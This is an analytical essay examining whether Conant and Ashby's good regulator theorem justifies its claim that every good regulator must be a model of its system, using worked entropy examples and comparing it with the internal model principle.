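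Thobani responds to the counterexamples by rejecting the definition of a model, arguing that a stronger notion is available, one that involves predictions an agent can use. (Thobani also uses a bicycle's suspension and a rock on a beach to raise similar difficulties for control theory's stricter definition.) Harwood's proposal to read the theorem as a result about entropy comes closer to dropping the concept of a model, though only from this theorem. The remaining option is to agree that the putter is a model and see what follows.

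Virgo and colleagues apply their own theorem to a doorstop. In their theorem, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its surroundings. The doorstop has one state, receives one possible input and performs one possible action, and it holds the door open by being there. An observer can still interpret it as believing that its surroundings are in some set of acceptable states. Since those states lead only to one another, the belief never has to be revised. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that the interpretation is worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. Most of the systems that interest them lie between the two, and they argue that any theorem that good regulators have models must cover the whole range.

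This position is consistent, but if even doorstops have models, learning that a brain has one tells us nothing new. The interesting question is then whether the brain's model is more like the doorstop's or the detective's. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and they decline to infer from their theorem that designers must begin by building a model. Conant and Ashby can't accept it so easily, given what they promised the airport engineer and the student of the brain. If a constant action is a model, the engineer may not need to represent the traffic, and the student of the brain may have nothing to look for.

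In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) offers a more hopeful way of accepting the consequence in the debate about computation. Even if every physical system implements every computation under some description, the claim that a system implements a *particular* computation can still be substantial, Curtis-Trudel argues, once the context has settled how to describe the system. A defender of the 1970 theorem could say the same about models, up to a point. The claim that a regulator is a model of the pheasant's flight under a particular mapping h, say "left barrel for left, right barrel for right", is definite and could be false. But the theorem states only that some mapping exists, without specifying which, and the constant mapping is always among the candidates.

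### Is it at least a necessary condition?

A more modest defence gives up the claim of sufficiency, as Schweizer does for minds. On this view, a regulator must be state-determined to be a model, but being state-determined isn't enough to make it one, so the theorem establishes part of what the title claims. Harwood mentions this reading as one for someone feeling "very generous". It deals with both the putter and the order form, because meeting one requirement for being a model doesn't make either of them a model.

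Schweizer can give up sufficiency because a computational theory of mind has other evidence to draw on, above all the intelligent behaviour it sets out to explain, which a bucket of water doesn't show. Conant and Ashby have only the mapping. If the mapping is necessary but not sufficient for being a model, the theorem no longer supports the claim in their paper's title. We can't infer from it that any regulator is a model, just as we can't infer that a suspect is guilty from the fact that the suspect was in town.

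The condition is also not necessary for having a model, at least as a condition on actions. The hunter who tosses a coin to choose between two barrels may understand the flight of pheasants perfectly, but he is not state-determined. A navigator who estimates a ship's position from a noisy signal surely has a model of where the ship is, but may give different orders on two occasions when the ship is in exactly the same place. A defender of the theorem can exclude the hunter as needlessly complex, and the navigator because he lacks the perfect information that the theorem assumes. But then every regulator the theorem covers is state-determined, whether it consults a detailed representation of the system or is a putter stuck at 63 degrees. Finding that some part of the brain met the condition would therefore give a neurologist no more reason to expect a representation there.

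## The case that something substantive remains

Conant and Ashby anticipated some of these objections and defended their definition, though their defence has gaps. But we can also set aside the word "model" and ask which differences between states a successful regulator must respond to and which it must ignore. We can learn more about this from the mathematics than the example of the fixed putter suggests.

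### Conant and Ashby's own defence

Conant and Ashby spend more space on the meaning of "model" than on the proof. After discussing model cathedrals and maps, they consider models that change over time. A current in a conducting network can reproduce, in real time, the flow of water under Arizona, and they think nobody would refuse to call it a model. A toy sailing boat is a harder case because it doesn't behave in proportion to the full-sized boat, but here too they found no boundary between what counts as a model and what doesn't.

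Conant and Ashby then tried to draw the line mathematically. They started from the strict definition, on which two relations are isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other. They loosened it by allowing two different relabellings, then by letting the relabellings merge elements, and finally by requiring only that one relation lie inside the translated version of the other. The result was the formula they had used to define good regulation a few pages earlier. They took this as a sign that regulation already involves some kind of morphism, but a critic could as easily take it as a sign that "isomorphism", loosened that far, no longer excludes much.

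Conant and Ashby chose to compare machines as *black boxes*, by their inputs and outputs alone. They had stricter definitions available. One, which they took from Hartmanis and Stearns, also requires the internal states of the two machines to correspond. In another, one machine decodes the other's output to recover the original input. A device that always gives the same output can't decode anything, so this definition would have excluded constants. Conant and Ashby don't explain why they didn't use it.

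This is a fair reply to someone who demands an exact border between models and everything else, but the triviality argument needs only one clear case of something that isn't a model. Midnight is clearly not day, even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night, and a putter fixed at 63 degrees looks like a similarly clear case. Conant and Ashby are also free to give "model" a technical meaning, as long as nobody then reads the word in their title in its ordinary sense.

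Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem tried to make the technical meaning of "model" more natural by recasting the title as the claim that a good key has to be a model of the lock it opens. The cuts on a key match the heights of the pins inside the lock, and a locksmith can work out one from the other, but nobody thinks the key predicts or understands anything. How close the match has to be depends on the lock. Some old locks have only a few fixed obstructions to stop the wrong key from turning, and a skeleton key, filed down to clear them, opens many such locks without matching any one of them in detail. A regulator that takes the same action in every state is like a skeleton key.

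Crutchfield defends the 1970 article by pointing to what came after it and rereading it in light of nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. Computational mechanics, which Crutchfield helped develop, is a theory of how much structure a process has. It groups all the histories of a process that give the same odds for its future, and so drops every distinction that makes no difference to prediction. The fact that Conant and Ashby's question led to fruitful work doesn't make their title true, but the idea of keeping only the distinctions that matter fits their mathematics better than the word "model" does.

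### Distinctions a regulator has to make

In the three-state table with all three actions working, the only outcome a regulator can produce in every state is a, so a regulator reaches H(Z) = 0 only by producing a every time. Here are the actions that do so.

| State | Actions that give a |
|---|---|
| s1 | r1 |
| s2 | r2, r3 |
| s3 | r3 |

The list for s1 shares no entries with the other two, so an optimal regulator must do something different in s1 than in s2 or s3. It may do the same thing in s2 and s3, because r3 works in both.

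In general, let A(s) be the set of actions that give the required outcome in state s. If A(s) and A(s′) have no member in common, then every regulator that always achieves the outcome acts differently in s and s′. One can call this a *forced distinction*. In the example, anyone who sees an optimal regulator's action can tell whether the state is s1. The answer is yes a third of the time, so it is worth

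(1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits,

and I(R;S), the number of bits that the action reveals about the state, can't be lower than that. The regulator that takes r1 in s1 and r3 otherwise reveals exactly this much.

This result is better than R = h(S) because it covers every optimal regulator, including those that randomize, and so needs no clause about simplicity. The regulator that takes r2 in s2 ninety-nine times out of a hundred is not a model under the 1970 definition, but it still makes the forced distinction. The result also constrains the mapping, since h(s1) must differ from h(s2) and h(s3), so h cannot be constant.

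It also gives a sensible result for the putter. On Thobani's sloping green, every angle works for every position of the hole, so the lists are all the same and the task doesn't require telling one position from another. At the other extreme, the shopkeeper who reorders whatever was sold has exactly one correct order size for each day's sales. No two lists overlap, so the order must reveal the sales completely. Copying is therefore unavoidable, which is a definite fact about the shop, although the order form is still not much of a model.

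The objection that the argument hardly uses the theorem is largely right. The argument takes two lines, uses entropy only in the final measurement, and draws its conclusion from the table ψ. But while the task determines how much detail the regulator must respond to, Conant and Ashby's proof adds an upper limit: their simplest optimal regulator never acts differently on two occasions when the system is in the same state, so it responds to no detail finer than the state.

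A regulator may also have to distinguish states when perfect success is impossible, but this depends on how often each state occurs. If r3 is unavailable and the three states are equally likely, always taking r2 is optimal, so the regulator needn't distinguish any of them. If s1 instead occurs half the time, s2 three-eighths of the time and s3 one-eighth, the best strategy produces outcome a in both s1 and s2. Neither r1 nor r2 produces a in both, so the regulator must tell those two states apart.

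Comparing states in pairs can miss some of what a task requires. Suppose a cook expects one of three equally likely guests and can make three dishes, and each guest is allergic to a different dish. Any two guests have a dish they can both eat, so no pair forces the cook to distinguish between them. But no dish suits all three, so the cook can't ignore who has come. A cook with a fixed rule could serve one dish to two of the guests and another to the third, and the dish would then reveal 0.918 bits about the guest. A cook who tosses a coin between the two safe dishes reveals less. The dish served rules out one guest and leaves two equally likely, so the uncertainty falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit, a reduction of only 0.58 bits. Both cooks succeed every time, but only the one with the fixed rule qualifies as a "model" in the 1970 sense, and that cook distinguishes between the guests more sharply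 than the task requires.

### Requisite variety

Ashby had already stated a general limit of this sort, the *law of requisite variety*, which he summarized by saying that only variety can destroy variety. In the simplest case, a regulator faces several possible disturbances, and under any fixed action each disturbance produces a different outcome. A regulator with only one action therefore leaves as many outcomes as there are disturbances. Two actions can halve that number, three can cut it to a third, and so on.

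One can derive a version for the 1970 setting in a single line:

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) − K = H(S) − I(R;S) − K.

The first inequality holds because learning the action can't, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. The second compares the uncertainty about the outcome with the uncertainty about the state once the action is known. If each action sends different states to different outcomes, the outcome identifies the state and K is zero. If an action sends up to k states to the same outcome, some uncertainty about the state can disappear without any help from the regulator, and K = log₂ k is the most that can disappear this way. The last step is the definition of mutual information. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) calculates this quantity between the regulator and the disturbance, and describes it as the information that a regulator can use to drive the system to its goal.

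When K is zero, a regulator's actions must carry at least one bit of information about the state for every bit of variation they remove from the outcome. A constant action carries no such information, so all of the system's variation reaches the outcome and H(Z) = H(S). The requirement holds for any regulator, whether or not it is optimal and whether or not it randomizes. Of the results related to the 1970 theorem, this one perhaps best supports the intuition behind the title, since it shows that a regulator cannot regulate such a system well while ignoring what the system does.

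K explains why the putter can succeed without varying the stroke. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this term "buffering" in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, and they warn against a popular version of the law that omits it and requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet copes with many kinds of food and poison. Ashby drew a similar contrast between a tortoise, whose shell makes all sorts of blows nearly harmless, and a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent and parry. Thobani's slope protects the golfer's score as the shell protects the tortoise. A defender could therefore restrict the theorem's larger claims to regulation that works by counteracting disturbances. Conant and Ashby don't make that restriction,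 and a constant action satisfies their definition with or without it.

When one knows the whole table, the law gives a weaker bound than the argument from forced distinctions. In the three-state example, H(S) is 1.58 bits. Some actions send two states to the same outcome, so K is 1 bit, and the law implies that perfect regulation needs at least 0.58 bits about the state. The real minimum is 0.918 bits. The law's bound is too low because K includes merging that doesn't produce the outcome the regulator wants. For example, r2 merges s1 with s3 but sends both to c. For the cook, however, the bound is exact, because the coin-tossing cook reveals 0.58 bits and no successful cook can reveal less.

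Enough variety also does not guarantee success. Two of the worst policies in the three-state table reveal the state completely. Several cyberneticians read the 1970 theorem as supplying the missing condition. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) treats it as a "law of requisite knowledge", which requires a system to know which action best compensates for each disturbance. Klaus Krippendorff's entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* calls it a stronger version of requisite variety, which requires a regulator to have both adequate variety and a homomorphic representation of the system.

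The requirement of knowledge is sound if "knowing" means no more than taking the right action. In that sense the putter knows what to do wherever the hole is, and the requirement follows from the definition of an optimal policy. Krippendorff's version claims more than the proof establishes, because the proof doesn't require h to preserve any relation among the system's states. Heylighen and Joslyn argue more cautiously that a controller choosing between two alternatives must be able to represent two possibilities, and hence one distinction. Forced distinctions are enough to support this claim, because if a regulator must act differently in s1 and s2, something in it has to differ between the two cases, even if only the voltage on a wire.

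### When the regulator and the system share an input

So far the regulator has had direct access to the system's state. Conant and Ashby remark that their result is "stronger" in the arrangement they illustrate with the hunter, where a disturbance D affects the system and the regulator separately. The system's state is then a function of the disturbance, S = σ(D), and a deterministic regulator's action is another function of it, R = ρ(D). If the theorem applies, some mapping h connects the two:

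ρ(d) = h(σ(d)) for every disturbance d.

Suppose two disturbances, d and d′, put the system into the same state. Then σ(d) = σ(d′), and so ρ(d) = ρ(d′). The regulator must therefore respond in the same way to all disturbances that put the system into the same state.

A deterministic regulator doesn't necessarily satisfy R = h(S). It can respond to each disturbance by a fixed rule and still react to details that have no effect on S. When the regulator observes S directly, those details never reach it, and R = h(S) means only that its response isn't random. Much of the triviality objection assumes this easier case.

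The 1970 proof carries over because, given only the system's state, variation caused by irrelevant detail is equivalent to a coin flip. If a hunter fires the first barrel under a clear sky and the second under a cloudy one, his choice looks random to someone who knows only which way the pheasant broke, just as it would if he had flipped a coin. By the lemma, an optimal regulator can vary its action within a state only among tied actions. The result therefore depends on the word "simplest" only when the table has ties. If there are none, the action of any optimal regulator is a function of S. For example, a hunter with a single-barrelled gun who lets the clouds influence his aim will sometimes hit and sometimes miss when the bird breaks left, and he could do better by ignoring the clouds.

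A small example with ties shows how much then depends on that word. Let the disturbance D consist of two fair bits, and let the system's state S be their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The regulator sees D and emits two bits. The outcome Z is the XOR of those two bits and S, so it is 0 whenever the regulator's bits are equal in state 0 or different in state 1. One regulator forwards D unchanged. Another computes the XOR of D's bits and emits 00 if it is 0 and 01 if it is 1.

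| Disturbance D | State S | Action of the forwarding regulator | Action of the XOR regulator | Outcome Z under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 | 01 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 01 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 00 | 0 |

Both regulators are deterministic and both are optimal, since the outcome never varies. But the forwarding regulator takes different actions for 00 and 11, although the system is in state 0 both times. Knowing the state still leaves two equally likely actions, so H(R|S) = 1 bit. Of the two, only the XOR regulator is a model in the 1970 sense.

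The definition now excludes most of the rules that regulate perfectly. There are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic rules from D to the action, because each of the four disturbances can lead to any of four actions. Of these, 32 keep the outcome constant, half at 0 and half at 1. Only 8 of the 32 assign the same action to disturbances that produce the same state, so the other 24 regulate perfectly but are not models. In this setting, copying the input is no longer enough to make a regulator a model. A constant action still counts as a "model", but it fails at the task and leaves a full bit of variation in the outcome.

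### Whether the simplest regulator is simple

To meet the theorem's condition in this example, a regulator has to compute the XOR of its inputs. This might be called the beginning of a model, because the regulator extracts the feature of the disturbance that matters and discards the rest. But the theorem applies only to the *simplest* optimal regulator, and an engineer might reasonably think the forwarding regulator is simpler.

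| | Forwarding regulator | XOR regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the action, H(R) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the action, given the state | 1 bit | 0 |
| Entropy of the action, given the disturbance | 0 | 0 |
| XOR gates needed | 0 | 1 |

The forwarding regulator needs only two wires, while the XOR regulator needs a logic gate, and this difference grows with the size of the problem. If D has a hundred bits and S is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, a regulator that emits a hundred bits can still succeed by forwarding them all. A regulator that computes S needs ninety-nine two-input XOR gates, and its action is then a single bit.

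In a comparison of several theorems about regulators, Ruffini describes the 1970 standard as avoiding unnecessary "randomness/complexity", as if these went together. They don't in the forwarding regulator, whose output contains irrelevant detail even though the regulator has hardly any machinery and no randomness, since its action follows from its input. Ruffini's own version of the theorem uses algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that copies its input need be no longer than one that computes an XOR, so this measure gives no general reason to prefer the regulator that Conant and Ashby would call simplest.

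Irrelevant detail often uses resources, however. Suppose the regulator's sensor is on a mountain and its actuator is in the valley, with a slow radio link between them. Sending one bit is faster than sending two, so it is better to compute the XOR of D's two bits at the top. If the actuator accepts only one bit, and the outcome is the XOR of that bit with S, then just two of the sixteen deterministic rules from D to a one-bit action keep the outcome constant. One emits the XOR of D's bits and the other emits its opposite. Every optimal regulator must then respond to the relevant feature and nothing else, however "simplest" is defined.

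The simplicity clause assumes the effect that such a bottleneck would have. If a real regulator does face a bottleneck, the conclusion has a basis in the task. One could argue that a brain faces one, because it has limited room for signals and memory. That argument would rest on facts about nerves and energy that aren't in the 1970 proof, and the proof doesn't establish how tight the limits are or which details they would force a brain to discard.

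### Wentworth's first repair

Wentworth's first repair allows the regulator's input to be any X, in place of S, that determines S exactly and affects the outcome only through S and the regulator's action. The disturbance D is one such input. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby originally intended this, and Harwood agrees in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the original proof covers it.

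Wentworth's caveat was that such a regulator need only be *equivalent* to one that reconstructs S and acts on it, meaning that the two respond to every input in the same way but may work differently inside. The XOR regulator, for example, could be a lookup table with one action for each of the four values of D. It would then contain no identifiable step that works out S. Its action would still have to reveal S, because it emits 00 in one state and 01 in the other.

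When h merges states, even this much can be missing. In a sorting office, for example, parcels under five kilograms might go onto one belt while heavier ones fall onto another. The input X is the parcel, with its size, colour and address, and the state S is its exact weight. A good regulator acts on weight alone, so it is equivalent to a machine that weighs each parcel to the gram, compares the result with five kilograms and works a trapdoor. But a trapdoor held shut by a suitable spring does the same job without registering whether a parcel weighs one kilogram or four. The repaired theorem applies equally to both, so finding out which one the office uses requires inspecting the mechanism. More generally, Harwood calls all these theorems "behavioural" as opposed to structural. They restrict what a regulator does with its inputs but leave open how it does it.

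Because a regulator seldom has enough information to work out the state exactly, Wentworth replaced S with the *posterior distribution*, the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed. If the goal is to maximize expected utility, the simplest optimal regulator acts differently on two observations only when they lead to different posteriors. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held when the goal is to minimize entropy, in which case a designer can't choose the best action for each observation separately, but Harwood proved that it does.

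The proof again uses the concavity of entropy. If a regulator randomizes between two actions on a given observation, and the two would lead to different overall outcome distributions, it can lower the outcome entropy by always taking one of them. Acting differently on two observations that lead to the same posterior is equivalent to randomizing between actions on a single combined observation, with an irrelevant detail determining which action is taken. So either the regulator can lower the entropy by treating the two observations alike, or the difference in action doesn't affect the outcome distribution and counts as unnecessary complexity.

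This is a real extension, because estimating a hidden state from imperfect evidence is much of what people do when they build models. But it has the same problem with simplicity. Suppose S is a fair bit and the regulator has two sensors that each read S correctly 80% of the time, independently. The regulator emits one bit, and the outcome is whether that bit matches S. When both sensors read 1, the probability that S is 1 is about 94%, and when both read 0, it is about 6%. When they disagree, it is exactly one-half, whichever sensor reads 1.

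A regulator that copies the first sensor and ignores the second is right 80% of the time, and no other rule can do better. Its outcome entropy, 0.72 bits, is the minimum. Yet when the sensors disagree, it acts differently depending on which one reads 1, although both cases lead to the same posterior. By Harwood's standard, it is therefore unnecessarily complex. A regulator that outputs 1 whenever either sensor reads 1 meets the standard and is also right 80% of the time, but it has to consult both sensors. If an engineer unplugs the second sensor, the copying regulator meets the standard too, because the two readings it can still receive lead to different posteriors, even though its rule, actions and errors have not changed.

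## Where the slogan goes beyond the proof

Wentworth and Harwood changed the theorem's assumptions to bring it closer to its title. Most later writers have instead relied on the original title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Almost every phrase in it goes beyond what Conant and Ashby proved, though some of the gaps are more serious than others.

### "Every good regulator"

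Conant and Ashby withdraw the "every" in their title when they write that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", though they dismiss the exceptions as unnecessarily complex. Thobani restates the remaining claim using "some": if a system has a good regulator, it has one that is state-determined. In the three-state table with all three actions working, an optimal regulator can mix r2 and r3 in s2 in any proportion. It is state-determined only if it always chooses r2 there or always chooses r3, so almost all the optimal regulators in this example are exceptions to the title.

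"Some" slightly understates what the proof shows, because the lemma applies to every optimal regulator and implies that all of them are state-determined when the table has no ties. "Every" is also correct if "good" is defined to include simplicity, as it is in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Under that definition, however, a hunter who never misses isn't a good regulator if he chooses between barrels by tossing a coin.

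The theorem also covers only optimal regulators, whereas people call a regulator good when it does its job well, even if it could do slightly better. Suppose the regulator in the three-state example takes r3 in s2 and s3, and in s1 takes r1 99 times in a hundred and r2 otherwise. Outcome c then occurs once in 300 occasions, and H(Z) is 0.03 bits. This regulator is not quite optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and its action in s1 is not a function of the state. The concavity argument shows only that some state-determined regulator does at least as well. Pilots, control towers and brains all make occasional mistakes, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover them.

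Low outcome entropy also doesn't guarantee a result that anyone wants. Scholten's primer imagines a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F (177°C). Its outcome never varies, so it is a perfect regulator by the 1970 standard. A room whose temperature is spread evenly between −25°C and 75°C averages a comfortable 25°C, but its entropy is 6.6 bits when temperatures are sorted into one-degree bands, compared with zero for the thermostat's room. Thobani reports a reviewer's charitable suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where the range lies was a matter of choice. This makes sense for a thermostat with a dial, but less for a gardener, who can bring every plant to the same outcome by letting them all die. This gap does the theorem little harm, though, because an optimal regulator whose action is determined by the system's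 state also exists when the goal is a low average loss.

### "Must be a model"

Virgo and colleagues borrow a distinction from Seth and Tsakiris between *being* a model and *having* one. A toy ship is a model of a ship, and a shipwright who owns the toy has a model of a ship. Under the 1970 definition, a regulator is a model in the same sense as the toy, because its actions correspond to the system's states. To *contain* a model, the regulator would need an inner part that stands for the system. To *use* the model, it would have to act on the basis of that part, and to *build* the model, it would need a past in which that part formed. The proof represents the regulator with a single variable, R, and doesn't describe its parts or its past.

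A defender might answer that R could be the whole state of the hunter's brain rather than his action, since Conant and Ashby describe his regulator as the variables in his brain. R = h(S) would then describe what goes on inside him. But any two brain states that move the gun in the same way give the same outcome, so many brain states would be tied. The simplest optimal hunter would be one whose brain state depends only on the bird. If unrelated thoughts sometimes cross his mind as he fires and sometimes don't, he is unnecessarily complex, and the theorem no longer implies that his brain is a model of anything.

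In the abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, a stronger claim than the title makes. In their comments on the proof, they weaken this to "a homo- or isomorphism" when the regulator and system share an input. The theorem itself requires only a mapping.

The three-state example contradicts the abstract, which claims an isomorphism for every regulator that is as successful and as simple as it can be. If any regulator in the example fits that description, it is the one that takes r1 in s1 and r3 in both s2 and s3. But this regulator is not isomorphic with the system, because r3 could correspond to either s2 or s3. In general, a regulator with fewer actions than its system has states cannot be isomorphic with it. For example, a control tower that chooses from a short list of instructions is not isomorphic with the traffic.

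Even "homomorphism" is too strong, because the states in the proof are just a list with probabilities attached and have no structure to preserve. If we shuffle the names of the states, and the columns of the table with them, every step of the proof still holds.

### "Of that system"

People usually want a model to capture a system's parts, the quantities that govern it and how one state leads to the next. The mapping h concerns only the system's state when the regulator acts.

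Suppose the pheasants in one wood alternate between flying left and right, while in another each flies left or right at random. In both woods half the birds go each way, and the same shots hit them. The probabilities P(S) and the table ψ are therefore identical, and so is the hunter's best rule, h. A hunter with a model of the first wood could predict which way the next bird will fly, but he can't do so from h alone.

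Conant and Ashby allow the variables to depend on earlier times, so that the setup can cover regulators with memory. We could therefore let S be the whole sequence of birds so far, including the one now in the air. The hunter's action would then be a function of that sequence. But only the latest bird affects whether he hits, so the best rule would still ignore the earlier ones and be the same in both woods.

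The mapping also depends on things outside the system. In the three-state example, an optimal regulator has to distinguish s1 from the other two states while r3 works, but if r3 breaks down, it can choose r2 every time. The "model" then loses all its detail because the regulator's equipment has changed, even though the system is the same.

### Devices that sense only the outcome

The theorem's setup also leaves out many of the devices that engineers call regulators. In comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway objected that the regulator there has no way of determining the outcome, and that time is absent. A room thermostat senses the outcome, which is the room's temperature, and needs no information about the weather. Kennaway concluded that all of control theory falls outside the theorem and asked for a practical example of something inside it. Harwood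 replied that a regulator with access to the state and the dynamics can predict the outcome without observing it, that one can imagine the same memoryless process repeating at each time step, and that the internal model principle deals with continuous time. Harwood also called the setup a toy model and offered no practical example. The shopkeeper who reorders each day's sales would be one, so the theorem does have practical applications, but it excludes the most familiar regulators. If a thermostat switches the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, the heating may be either on or off at 20°C, depending on which threshold the room last crossed, so the thermostat's action is not a function of the current temperature, indoors or out.

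### Should designers begin by building a model?

Conant and Ashby conclude that the would-be model-maker now has "a rigorous theorem to justify his work". They have in mind an engineer who makes a representation of the flows and events around an airport before designing the control tower's rules. In the theorem, however, the "model" is the finished regulator, here the tower's rule for responding to each situation. The engineer's representation is neither the system nor the regulator, and no variable in the proof stands for it.

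A designer can find the best regulator without such a representation. Suppose the designer knows the names of the three states and three actions but has never seen the table. The designer tries each of the 27 mappings from states to actions thirty times, with the states equally likely, and records only how many different outcomes each mapping produces. Two of the mappings always give a single outcome. Each of the others has at most about five chances in a million of giving a single outcome in all thirty trials. After 810 trials, the designer can choose a mapping that gave only one outcome, which is almost certainly optimal, without having recorded what any action does in any state.

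Conant and Ashby write that successful regulation implies that a sufficiently similar model "must have been built", either explicitly or because it "simply developed as the regulator was improved". If a model can develop through trial and error, a designer doesn't have to start by building one just because the finished regulator must have one.

Engineers do have good reasons to begin with a model. Trial and error is fine on a workbench but unacceptable with an aircraft full of passengers. It also becomes unworkable as the number of possible mappings grows, and a simulation can rule out most of them in advance. These reasons depend on how much harm mistakes would do and how large the search is, so they would hold even if the best regulators turned out to be random.

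### Does a brain have to learn a model?

The other practical conclusion, stated in the abstract, is that a brain must proceed, "in learning, by the formation of a model" of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. But the proof doesn't concern learning. Conant and Ashby compare finished policies, and Harwood told Kennaway that theorems of this kind concern optimal behaviour, "not how that behaviour is learned". A brain that could still improve its policy by learning is not yet optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thobani found the claim about learning repeated in a paper of advice for new robotics students, which cites the theorem and the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

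The psychology article that Thobani criticizes is more cautious than Thobani's description of it. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) write that the theorem "suggests", rather than proves, that a brain must build and use a model. They add that part of this model will consist of conditionals, which state how likely a behaviour is to have a given outcome in given circumstances.

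Such a conditional links a state and an action to an outcome, as the table ψ does, whereas the mapping h links a state only to an action. The rule "r1 in s1, r3 in s2 and s3" gives outcome a every time and uses three of the table's nine cells. Each of the other six could contain a, b or c without making the rule less successful, so the rule is optimal for all 3⁶ = 729 resulting tables. A regulator can follow it without information about which of these tables it faces or what other actions would lead to.

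Seligman and colleagues also describe an experiment that shows how little the theorem can contribute here. Animals heard a tone and, five seconds later, received a shock. They learned to jump a barrier as soon as the tone began, which stopped the tone and prevented the shock. Behaviourists held that the animals had come to fear the tone and jumped to silence it. Cognitive theorists held that the animals expected a jump to prevent the shock. Once an animal jumps every time, it hears the tone without being shocked, so if the behaviourists were right, its fear should fade and the jumping should stop. But if the animal expects jumping to prevent shocks, it should keep jumping, because every jump confirms that expectation. The animals were still jumping hundreds of trials later, which supports the cognitive theory.

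On both theories, the trained animal jumps when the tone sounds and otherwise stays put. Its action is a function of the state, so we can't tell from R = h(S) whether the animal has an expectation. The experimenters could tell, because they found a situation in which the two theories predict different behaviour. Seligman and colleagues also cite recordings from rats at a fork in a maze. Before the rat turns, activity in its brain's map of the maze spreads alternately down the two arms. Such evidence bears directly on whether a brain contains a model.

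### How the stronger reading travels

Restatements of the theorem often replace "be a model" with something stronger. In one common version, a good regulator must contain a model of its system or have access to one. But the regulator in the proof has direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't need a model to find out what that state is.

The strong and weak readings sometimes appear side by side. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) introduces the theorem as the claim that "effective controllers must internally model their environment". Its formal version, a few lines later, requires only that the simplest optimal regulator be a "homomorphic image" of the system. It does not require anything to be internal. Even that is more than the proof shows, since the proof supplies only a mapping, with no structure for it to preserve. The paper correctly adds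 that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. The paper then requires the model to capture every feature needed for control, which may include spatial, temporal and social structures and their dynamics. It concludes that good decisions must account for future effects. This may be sound advice, but it can't follow from the theorem, which covers only one action at one moment.

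*From Maps to Metabolism* responds to people who invoke the theorem to argue that machines could be conscious, which is a particular reason to check the premise. Yet it states that the theorem "establishes that the model must be present". Its example is a thermostat, which it describes as containing a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". But room temperature is the outcome that a thermostat regulates, whereas the theorem relates a regulator to the system's state. Even if we treat room temperature as S, a thermostat with separate thresholds for on and off doesn't satisfy R = h(S).

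The proven result can be stated without the word "model". It applies when a regulator sees the exact state of a system before it acts, and the state and the action together determine the outcome. In that case, at least one policy that assigns a single action to each state achieves the lowest outcome entropy any policy can. Any other policy that achieves this minimum randomizes, if at all, only between actions that give the same outcome in that state.

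## Whether a stricter structural definition escapes the objection

The fixed putter qualifies as a model because the 1970 definition concerns only one moment and lets h merge all the system's states into a single action. A stricter definition could require the regulator to change in step with the world outside it, without merging any states. Control theorists have proved results of this kind since the 1970s, under the name *internal model principle*. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) showed that a feedback regulator must incorporate "a dynamic model" of the outside world to which it responds. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restated the result using only sets and functions, and Thobani attacks this version.

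### A controller that runs on its own

Wonham divides the world into three parts. The *exosystem* generates the signals that the *controller* has to follow or cancel, and the *plant* is whatever the controller acts on. For a ship's autopilot, the exosystem could be the swell and the plant the ship. At each time step, a fixed rule determines the next joint state of all three parts from the current one. The exosystem follows its own rule, which the other two parts can't influence. The joint states that count as success make up the set K.

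Suppose something pushes a pointer alternately left and right, and a controller must keep it still. At each step, the controller's setting cancels a push in one direction. If the setting matches the push, the pointer stays still and the controller switches to the other setting. Otherwise the pointer moves, and this error signal stops the controller from switching.

| Push now | Setting now | Does the pointer stay still? | Next push | Next setting |
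|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | right | right |
| right | right | yes | left | left |
| left | right | no | right | right |
| right | left | no | left | left |

This arrangement meets all four of Wonham's assumptions. *Internal stability* means that the whole arrangement, wherever it starts, ends up among states in which the exosystem's state determines everything else. Here every row leads to one of the first two rows. *Perfect regulation* means that all those final states count as success. *Error feedback* means that outside signals drive the controller only after a failure, so while the joint state is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. *Detectability* means that watching the controller for long enough would reveal the exosystem's starting state.

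Let f(e) be the controller state that accompanies the exosystem state e once regulation is perfect. Wonham concludes that the controller then follows some rule α_C of its own, that f is injective, and that

α_C(f(e)) = f(α_E(e)),

where α_E is the exosystem's rule. This is the condition for a homomorphism, applied to the relation "comes next". Since f is also injective, the controller contains an isomorphic copy of the exosystem. Conant and Ashby claimed as much in their abstract without proving it. What they did prove, that the regulator's state is a function of the state outside, is already part of internal stability, as Thobani notes.

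A constant controller now fails because it would cancel only half the pushes. A controller that copies the last push also fails, because it would be wrong every time.

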